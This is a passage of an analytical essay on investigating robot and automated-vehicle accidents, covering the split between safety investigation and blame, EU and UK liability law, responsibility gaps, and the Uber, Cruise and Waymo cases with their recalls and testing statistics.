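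Investigators can still criticise the manufacturer in a case like this. If its engineers considered the conflict between her wishes and her safety and chose a defensible priority, investigators can record that choice and the objections to it. If nobody considered the conflict, investigators can say so with high confidence, even though reasonable people might have chosen the same action as the robot.

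## Using the findings to decide who is accountable

Suppose an engineer tells investigators that nobody at her company considered what the care robot should do if it could prevent a resident from falling. The company learns what to change, and the resident's lawyer gains perhaps the best evidence in the case. But the engineer may not tell investigators this if she expects it to be used in court. Safety investigators therefore usually leave blame to police, regulators and courts, who often need the same evidence.

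### Why safety investigators do not assign blame

The practice of separating investigation from blame is best established in aviation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules for investigating air accidents, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Winfield and colleagues describe a similar separation inside airlines and hospitals, where safety teams normally keep what staff tell them from managers and out of disciplinary proceedings.

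They also write that nobody may use the information from a major air accident investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, but in practice the protection is weaker. The EU regulation they cite lets the authorities release protected records if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), England's Court of Appeal let the family of a passenger who had died in a vintage biplane use the official accident report in their claim against the pilot. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the High Court let the police have film from the cockpit but not the pilot's statements to investigators. In the United States, by contrast, parties to a damages claim may not use the NTSB's conclusions, but they may use its investigators' factual reports.

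The Shoreham compromise would suit robot accidents fairly well. Investigators could keep interviews confidential, since a witness who fears prosecution may stay silent, and let the injured person see the log, since a recorder stores the same data whoever reads it later. But manufacturers mostly decide what their robots record, and a company that expects its logs to appear in court may choose to record less. Sharing logs would therefore work best where the law also requires companies to keep them.

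Britain plans to apply the aviation model to self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors whose main purpose is to understand and reduce risks. Their role does not include establishing blame or liability. They will be able to demand information, search premises (normally with a warrant) and require the police to let them interview a suspect first. Anyone who obstructs them could go to prison for up to two years.

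Their reports may include findings from which a reader could infer blame, but not an opinion about blame. An inspector could presumably write "the designers knew about prediction errors of this size and left no margin for them", but not "the designers were negligent".

None of this was in force when the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. In October 2026, techUK wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that it still expected another consultation, on the wider framework, around the turn of the year. The inspectors will be able to investigate only incidents involving authorised automated vehicles, so the care robot's resident could not call on them.

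### What the separation costs injured people

Inspectors can search a manufacturer's offices, which an injured pedestrian cannot do, but they will commit an offence if they disclose what they find without legal authority. The Department for Transport also plans a "data-sharing firewall" to prevent the regulator who imposes sanctions from obtaining the inspectors' evidence, according to its call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). The regulator and the pedestrian will therefore each have to collect their own evidence.

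Some details of the Act reduce this problem. Inspectors may seize an item only if copying it would not be enough, so the manufacturer will usually still have the original log. A court can order the company to produce it, and the company can also consent to the inspectors releasing what it gave them. The government has not yet decided when courts may use the inspectors' reports and evidence. Insurers have the same problem, and Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls access to vehicle data one of the most significant unresolved issues.

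Compensation that does not depend on fault would reduce the need for evidence. Under a 2018 British law, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove negligence. The victim may still need the vehicle's log to show that it was driving itself. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) doubts that the law covers the robotaxis that began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, because a safety driver supervises them.

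### From a fault to the people behind it

Once investigators have classified a fault, the people who do assign blame know whose choices to examine.

| Finding | Whose choices it puts in question | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification fault | The author of the rule and the managers who approved it | Did they consider this situation, and why did they choose this priority? |
| Implementation fault | The programmer and the testers | How did the mistake get through review? |
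| Input fault | The sensor's supplier and the team behind the prediction software | Who decided that this error rate was acceptable? |
| Harmful learned preference | The people who chose the model, training data and rewards | Did they test scenes like this one? |
| Harmful setting | The user and the designer of the menu | Did the menu explain what the setting would do in an emergency? |
| Poor supervision or maintenance | The operator and the employer | Could a person realistically do this job as the employer had set it up? |
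| Unsafe design approved for use | The regulator or certifier | What evidence did it ask for? |

The table shows where to look, but it cannot show that anyone is to blame. Blame usually depends on what a person knew, what she could have done differently and whether it was her job to do it, and the robot's log contains none of that. Suppose a supplier sold the manufacturer a microphone with a stated range of two metres, and the manufacturer put it in a robot that was meant to hear calls from the next room. The input fault would start at the microphone, even though the supplier did nothing wrong.

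Investigators need to take similar care with settings. Charisi and colleagues suggest that users of care robots might configure the robot's ethics or choose from a few presets, and warn that many will keep the default. If a resident never opened the menu, the manufacturer is responsible for the priority set by the default. If she did tell the robot to stay out of her way, it matters whether anyone had explained that it would then not intervene even if she was walking towards an open cellar.

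Several people can also be responsible for the same accident without any of them being less responsible. If a programmer reverses a comparison and a tester approves the code without running it, the tester's carelessness doesn't make the programmer's mistake any less careless.

### The Tempe prosecution and the moral crumple zone

After the Uber crash in Tempe, which had causes in the software, the company and the supervision of the vehicle, prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about the company's safety culture. In 2020, a grand jury in Maricopa County indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, and her lawyers argued that she had been looking at work messages and only listening to a television show. In July 2023, she pleaded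 guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with the pedestrian's family within two weeks of the crash, so no trial examined how much the software's designers were to blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where operators had to take over from automation that had left them poorly informed.

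Elish's point is about blame that is out of proportion to control, which is consistent with the Tempe operator deserving some blame. Watching the road was her job, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would have had time to react. She also had far more control over the outcome than the cleaner who followed instructions to disinfect Rose's robot.

Another reply is that operators will stop paying attention if they can always blame the system. This is a reasonable worry, but punishment has limited effect when the task is badly designed. Watching a machine that rarely failed was tedious, and threatening the operator with prison would not have changed that.

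The charge against the operator seems defensible. Prosecutors decided the question of the company's liability eight months before the safety investigators had finished, which is harder to defend. However, corporate crimes are difficult to prove, and prosecutors might have reached the same decision later.

Britain has tried to prevent one version of the problem. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, with some exceptions, the person in the driving seat of an authorised vehicle commits no offence through the way it drives while the automation is engaged. This protection was also not yet in force when the Act became law. It would not cover someone in the Tempe operator's position, because her test vehicle needed a person to watch it. London's safety drivers have a similar job.

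### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have also worried about the opposite outcome, in which nobody is responsible at all. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, who later co-wrote the paper by Charisi and colleagues, argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use can change its behaviour in ways that its makers cannot predict, even in principle.
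3. Its operator cannot predict or control those changes either.
4. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close.

The first step is the weakest. People are often responsible for things they could not predict in detail, such as what an untrained dog will do in a playground, because they could predict the general danger and chose to take the risk. The care robot's maker could not have known that the robot would ignore this resident, but it could have known that such robots sometimes carry on when they should stop, and it could have replayed a few hundred similar scenes before selling one. The maker had control over whether to sell the robot without those tests.

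The argument is also stronger for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, which are the kind Matthias was writing about. If a manufacturer freezes the model before sale, the robot in the resident's house behaves like the one the company tested, apart from random variation, and the company can estimate how often it fails.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argues that automated systems usually act in collaboration with people who set their goals, monitor them and can change or stop them, and that these people should normally bear responsibility. This works well for a company that can update every robot it has sold, but is less fair to a resident who can technically switch the robot off yet doesn't know when she should.

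A failure could be so strange that no reasonable test would have revealed it, and then perhaps nobody is culpable. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates culpability from other kinds of responsibility, including the duty to explain what happened. Even if nobody at the manufacturer deserves punishment, the company can still owe the resident an explanation, which it cannot give if the robot did not record its decisions.

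In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), John Danaher also warns that people tend to want someone to punish after a serious injury, and may punish someone even if nobody deserves it. A responsibility gap can therefore produce a moral crumple zone.

### Liability for a defective product

Courts can award the resident compensation without finding anyone to blame. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed the wording to "after 8 December", and some legal summaries still give "after 9 December".) The 1985 directive still governs older products, and according to Legal 500's *Cross-border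 Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the two directives will operate side by side for about ten years.

The new directive treats software as a product, so a robot's ethics programming can be defective even if every physical part works. The manufacturer remains liable for defects in updates it controls, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

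A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume some of this in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
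| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

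The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the fault was in the specification, and the care robot's rules forbade it to hurt people but did not mention rescues. The fact that the robot did what its designers told it to do would not in itself be a defence. But a robot that carries tea past a resident who needs rescuing does not look as if it is malfunctioning, and there may be no mandatory rule about rescues. The resident's lawyer would probably have to argue directly that people are entitled to expect more of a care robot, or rely on technical complexity.

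How the company sold the robot could decide the case. The court has to consider how the product was presented, the needs of its intended users and, if its purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so. The claim would be strong if the company advertised the robot as preventing falls, but much weaker if it sold the robot only to carry drinks. Evidence that experienced carers would all have stepped in might help to show what people can reasonably expect of the robot.

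The company could escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That would be difficult, because Dennis and Fisher had pointed out by 2018 that many ethical layers can only choose among actions that other software proposes. The company would also have a defence if the defect resulted from complying with the law, so a law that required the wrong priority could leave the resident without a claim.

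If the manufacturer later adds a rescue rule, that alone does not prove the old version was defective. Companies therefore have less reason to delay a repair until the case is over.

The court can reduce the resident's compensation if she was partly at fault, for instance by choosing a setting despite a clear warning. It cannot reduce the company's liability to her even if a third party, such as a hacker or a cleaner, also contributed to the accident.

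If the company withholds the log, the resident first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. Charisi and colleagues foresaw that manufacturers might regard their robots' ethical reasoning as proprietary. The directive deals with this by letting courts keep trade secrets confidential during and after the case. A court can also require evidence in an easily understood form, so the company might have to explain what "0031: continue task" means.

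If the company refuses to hand over the log, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The resident still has to link the defect to her fall, which could be difficult. The court presumes causation when the damage is typical of the defect, but without the log the defect may remain unknown. She might then also need the presumption about technical complexity.

A larger problem is that the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A company whose robot never recorded the options it was choosing between has no such record to disclose, so it could be better off than a competitor that kept records. Courts can reduce this advantage by accepting that the missing data made proof excessively difficult, but a duty to record the decisions would be more reliable.

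The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and personal data. If a robot humiliated the resident without making her ill, the directive would probably not cover the harm. She has three years to bring a claim from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. If she learns of the defect only from a safety investigation's report, the three years could start when the report is published.

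Other laws may make claims easier. An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system new rights to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are split over reviving such rules. Britain's Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, but its final report is expected only in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

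### The Cruise crash

A lawsuit starts with someone who knows they were harmed and has some idea how. Regulators often depend on the company for that information, and a crash in San Francisco showed that this can go badly wrong.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

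Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it pulled over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. One of the taxi's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software detected them only briefly and did not keep tracking them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

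The misreading of the collision was an input fault. There was arguably a specification fault too, because the designers had let the taxi move after a collision without first making sure that nobody was under it. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, since a stationary car in a traffic lane endangers others. But the designers had put clearing the road ahead of checking for a trapped person, probably without thinking of it as an ethical decision.

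Cruise then failed to tell officials plainly what had happened. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff planned to let officials see the dragging for themselves in the full video. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably interrupted the video, and staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

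| Authority | Action | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Penalty of $112,500 in June 2024 | Incomplete information about the crash |
| NHTSA | Penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
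| US Department of Justice | Fine of $500,000 in November 2024 | False report to a federal investigation |

Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise had commissioned, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Cruise later admitted, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, that it had provided a false report to influence the federal investigation. This admission is more serious than what Quinn Emanuel reported, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own inquiry to determine what the company meant to do.

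The three financial penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told officials, not for dragging the pedestrian. This makes sense because a false report is easier to prove than a bad design, and an investigation cannot get far without honest reports. Cruise also had to recall its software, and it reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million.

### Reporting duties under the EU AI Act

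Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The provider must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that updated the care robot after the fall without informing the authorities could break that rule.

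Like the Act's logging duties, this duty depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so it seems unlikely to have much effect before 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 73 of the AI Act may never apply directly to the care robot. Only a few of the Act's articles now apply directly to machinery, and the original text did not include Article 73 among them. If the robot counts as a medical device, the Act would require its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law has its own system for reporting injuries. For ordinary consumer products, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation already requires manufacturers to report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health, but not what the robot was comparing when it made its choice.

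### Does talk of a robot's ethics excuse its makers?

Some critics object to the whole vocabulary of robot ethics. Readers who see a headline about a robot's immoral choice may blame the robot and forget about the company that programmed it.

This fear has some basis. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for paying for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. A robot has no money, so its victims could recover only what somebody else had set aside or insured, and the manufacturer might avoid paying the rest. The EU did not adopt the proposal, and under the revised Product Liability Directive only people and organisations can be liable.

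Researchers who want robots to have ethical rules have generally not claimed that robots are to blame for breaking them. In 2011, Winfield helped write a set of British principles which hold that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Winfield and Jirotka call the ethical black box essential to establishing accountability. Charisi and colleagues explain that a robot's motivation to behave ethically comes from its designers, its users and regulators.

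A more worrying suggestion of theirs is that if society is to have confidence in the ethics of a class of robots, such as driverless cars, it should accept some collective responsibility for those ethics. That is fair if a legislature debated the robots' priorities and wrote them into law, but if a company chose them in private, this would spread the company's responsibility among people who had no say.

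Avoiding ethical language can also obscure who is accountable. Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking looked like a technical setting, and people who see it that way are unlikely to ask who decided how to weigh a pedestrian's life against the inconvenience of needless braking. They are more likely to ask if the delay is called a value choice.

Investigators can guard against the objection by rewriting each finding with a person or an organisation as its subject. "The robot put the tea first" might become "the product team weighted delays more heavily than falls, and the safety manager approved it". If they cannot find out who chose the weights, they should report that the manufacturer kept no record of the decision.

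## Changing the robot to prevent recurrence

Once a finding names the people who weighted delays more heavily than falls, investigators can tell those people what to change. A recommendation to "improve safety near stairs" would achieve little, because nobody could tell whose job it was or when it was finished. Investigators need to name the fault, the change, the person who must make it and the test that will show whether it worked. For the care robot, they might write:

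- Fault: the robot steps in only if it predicts that someone will pass within 0.5 m of a hazard, although its predictions are often wrong by 0.4 m or more.
- Change: raise the distance enough to allow for this error.
- Person responsible: the head of the planning team, who must reply within 30 days.
- Test: the new version steps in when engineers replay the accident, and its needless interventions in 10,000 simulated encounters stay below a limit agreed beforehand.

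The person responsible must be someone who controls the cause, unlike the cleaner in Rose's case.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Problem | Remedy | In the care robot | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input fault | Better sensing or prediction | Add a sensor to the cellar door | More surveillance of her home |
| Implementation fault | Corrected program | Fix the reversed comparison | Other code may rely on the mistake |
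| Specification fault | New or reordered rule | Add a duty to prevent falls | The robot blocks people who are in no danger |
| Missing option | Wider option set | Let the robot call out a warning | Slower decisions |
| Harmful setting | Restricted setting | "Keep out of my way" stops applying near open stairs | The robot overrides her wishes |
| No reliable repair yet | Withdrawal from a task | The robot stops carrying drinks | She carries hot tea past the cellar herself |

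Giving the robot more possible actions is sometimes the best remedy, even when its rules are also at fault. For example, a robot that can warn a resident that the cellar door is open may not have to choose between blocking her way and letting her fall.

Restrictions are useful because a company can impose them before it has a repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo robotaxis that might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane on a faster road. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. Every affected car had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to a letter from NHTSA. The cars detected the water, so the fault seems to lie in how the software responded to it.

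### Why a new ethical rule can go wrong

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a program for a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The program failed as follows:

1. People could leave only if they could see, and at night they could see only with the lights on.
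2. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.
3. The lights were therefore a slightly bad effect that served as the means to a good one, so the principle ruled them out.
4. Without the lights, an evacuation could not succeed, so the home did not attempt one.

A program that added up the values would have accepted −1 to gain +10. The designers had intended the home to switch on the lights and evacuate, but had not fully understood what the principle required. They could not at first agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a side effect of the lights, so that the lights no longer count as bad and the home can use them.

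Some developers hope that if the people affected approve a robot's values and priorities, no further checking will be needed. The smart home is a good argument against this, since most people would have approved each of its rules.

A new rule can also fail because of how it interacts with other rules. Dyoub and Lisi list four structural errors to look for in a set of ethical rules: missing rules, contradictions, circular dependencies and redundancy. They detect these by converting the rules into a kind of diagram called a Petri net and working out which conclusions the software can reach. If the care robot's new rescue rule applies when "stairs_open" is true, but no sensor or other rule ever sets "stairs_open", the rule would look correct but never fire. If it did fire, it might contradict an older rule about staying out of the resident's way.

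### Who may approve the exchange?

Even a rule that works as intended can make some things worse. Suppose engineers increase the distance at which the care robot steps in, then measure the effect in a very large number of simulated encounters between residents and hazards.

| Per 10,000 encounters | Old distance | New distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interventions | 4 | 1 |
| Needless interventions | 20 | 90 |

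The change prevents three missed interventions and adds 70 needless ones, or about 23 needless interventions for each missed one it prevents. The number per fall prevented is higher still, because some missed interventions do not end in a fall. Residents who would accept only 14 needless interruptions to prevent a fall should therefore reject the change. For a resident who has 20 such encounters a day, the robot would get in her way needlessly every five or six days instead of every 25.

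An intermediate distance may be a better compromise. Suppose it results in two missed interventions and 40 needless ones. Moving from the old distance to the intermediate one adds 10 needless interventions for each missed one it prevents, but moving from there to the larger distance adds 50. The same residents should accept the intermediate distance and refuse the larger one. Engineers would not discover this if they tested only two distances.

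The engineers can measure these rates, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide how many interruptions are acceptable to prevent one fall. The manufacturer has an incentive to favor preventing falls, because a fall can lead to a lawsuit and a blocked hallway rarely does. The resident has the strongest claim to decide, since she faces both the falls and the interruptions. But the manufacturer has to choose a default for thousands of people who will never open the menu.

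It would be reasonable for an independent panel that includes residents to approve the default and a permitted range, and for each resident to choose within that range. If a resident could not understand the choice, whoever may legally make such decisions for her would choose instead. No such panel seems to exist for social robots, so in practice the manufacturer decides.

### Checks before and after release

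Engineers should first replay the accident on the old software to check that the replay reproduces the fault, and on the new software to check that the repair works. They can then vary the resident's speed, her route and the lighting, in case the repair works only for the exact scene in the log.

They also need to replay past cases, which software engineers call regression testing. The cases should include old accidents, near misses and many harmless encounters, since only the harmless ones reveal needless interventions. It helps to hide some cases from the developers so that they cannot tune the robot to pass them.

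If the robot follows written rules, engineers who change them should repeat the formal verification from the beginning and recheck its assumptions, because a proof about the old rules does not cover the new ones. Verifying the NAO's ethical layer took days, which is slow but practical before a release.

Verification cannot show that the rules themselves are right, so Dennis adds two other kinds of check in her slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. Sanity checks test, for example, whether the robot always respects legal limits. In scenario probing, engineers decide the right action for a particular situation and check that the robot takes it. She and her colleagues probed the rules of an uncrewed aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. They varied which landing sites were available and checked that the aircraft chose a public road only when there was no empty field. In other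 tests, they varied whether its plans succeeded. For the care robot, engineers could test what happens when it is on the wrong side of the resident, or when she walks round it.

Some robots adjust their priorities to their users over time, so a check before sale soon goes out of date. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a robot could test itself against standard scenarios as it learns and flag preferences that conflict with standard ethics.

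The manufacturer should update a few robots first, and decide beforehand what result would make it stop the rollout. It needs to count encounters as well as complaints, because complaints could fall simply because the robots are being used less.

### Why 30,000 trials

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show that the new robot misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 interventions. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is 29,956. After about 30,000 trials without a failure, the manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is lower. Dividing three by the target rate gives the approximate number of trials needed.

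A single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000, and even robots that are better than they need to be often have one. A robot that misses 1 in 20,000 interventions, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A robot that misses a tenth as many as allowed has a 74% chance.

At five minutes each, 30,000 physical trials would take more than 100 days without a break, so most would have to be simulations. But the simulations can all share a mistake. If every simulated resident stops when the robot gets in her way, 30,000 successes are little evidence of how the robot would behave around residents who don't.

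### Cruise's collision software

Cruise had to fix a much rarer failure after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In November 2023, it recalled 950 vehicles and changed their collision-response software so that a car would stay where it was in some situations where it would previously have pulled over. The company estimated that, without the change, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

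Even at the highest crash rate in that range, Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Ordinary test driving could hardly have shown this, so replay and simulation mattered more.

Public descriptions of the recall don't make clear whether Cruise improved the software's recognition of collisions, changed the rule about when to pull over, or both. There is also no evidence of how the repair performed in a driverless service, because Cruise had already suspended its own and never restarted it. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

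### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's recall over school buses is closer than Cruise's to a real case of badly ordered priorities. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes classified itself as being in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

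The repair stopped the software from ranking "don't hold up other vehicles" above "stay still for a school bus". Waymo did not describe this as an ethical matter, but the original ranking put the bus's progress above the safety of children who might be crossing. This specification fault did no known harm until the new prediction method exposed it. Manufacturers therefore need to recheck a robot's priorities after changing its sensors or predictions, even if the rules have not changed.

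Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025, found the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued after the update. In January 2026, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report published in March, describes one on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human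 drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

Reordering the priorities could not have prevented this, because a person had given the car a false answer, which is an input fault. There may also have been a specification fault, because one mistaken answer was enough to let a stopped car proceed. The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant answered "No" or why the car needed to ask. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause and intended to issue recommendations.

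In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

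This does not yet show that the repair failed. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period after the repair was much longer, so more incidents could have happened after the repair even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. Outsiders cannot calculate the incident rate because NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

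Waymo's own comparison has a similar weakness. CBS News quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would need to account for how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

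Waymo also had to restrict its cars repeatedly in 2026 because they kept driving into closed parts of freeways.

| 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April | Six entries into construction zones around Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had added other precautions |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones near San Francisco | Restricted freeway driving again, then began a software update on 16 June |
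| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | New restrictions on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more entries | Further restrictions, then a halt to all US freeway driving |

The spring counts come from The Washington Times (2026). InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis Because They Could Drive Into Closed Highway Construction Lanes* quotes Waymo's chronology of the restrictions. A copy of the recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), gives the date of the update. The autumn counts come from Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper article based partly on Carscoops.

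Waymo attributed the spring incidents to cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. This wording leaves open whether the fault was in the cars' priorities, their perception or both. An investigator would want to know which it was for each car, because better recognition of cones will not help if the car detected them but gave priority to avoiding another hazard.

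California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November, before Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company filed a new recall on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

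A separate recall filed the same day involved a crash. According to Tiền Phong, a Waymo car correctly stopped in May for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the officer's order to stop but did not keep it in force while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

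### One fault in every vehicle

Robots that share software can all make the same mistake, whereas one human driver misjudging a school bus does not cause other drivers to do so. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the two November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. Seven cars had driven between the cones on a single day, 18 May.

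A shared repair also spreads quickly, as the school bus update did in 12 days, but so would any mistake in it. Waymo released that update in stages, which gives a company a chance to notice a problem before every car has it. After a care robot's accident, investigators should immediately ask how many robots run the same version, and whether to restrict them all before the cause is certain. A temporary restriction is easy to justify if it only stops the robots delivering tea, but harder if residents rely on them to call for help.

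Another company's robot may have the same fault in different code. Instead of sharing code, makers could share a description of the accident, including where everyone was, how the robot's software had interpreted the situation, which options the robot had and what it should have done. Any maker of driverless cars could then test, without seeing Cruise's code, whether its own car will move off with someone trapped underneath.

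US airlines already pool safety data, with names removed, in a programme run with the aviation regulator. Makers of driverless cars must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they would not normally have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Companies may be reluctant to share near misses because the data could help competitors or injured people's lawyers. A neutral body could remove names and commercial details before passing the scenes on. It would also have to remove a care robot's images of people's homes, which would make the scenes less realistic but probably still good enough for testing.

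### When nobody has to follow a recommendation

The NTSB has no enforcement authority over Waymo, although transport companies typically adopt its recommendations (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). NHTSA can order a recall, and California's regulator could ban Waymo's cars from freeways.

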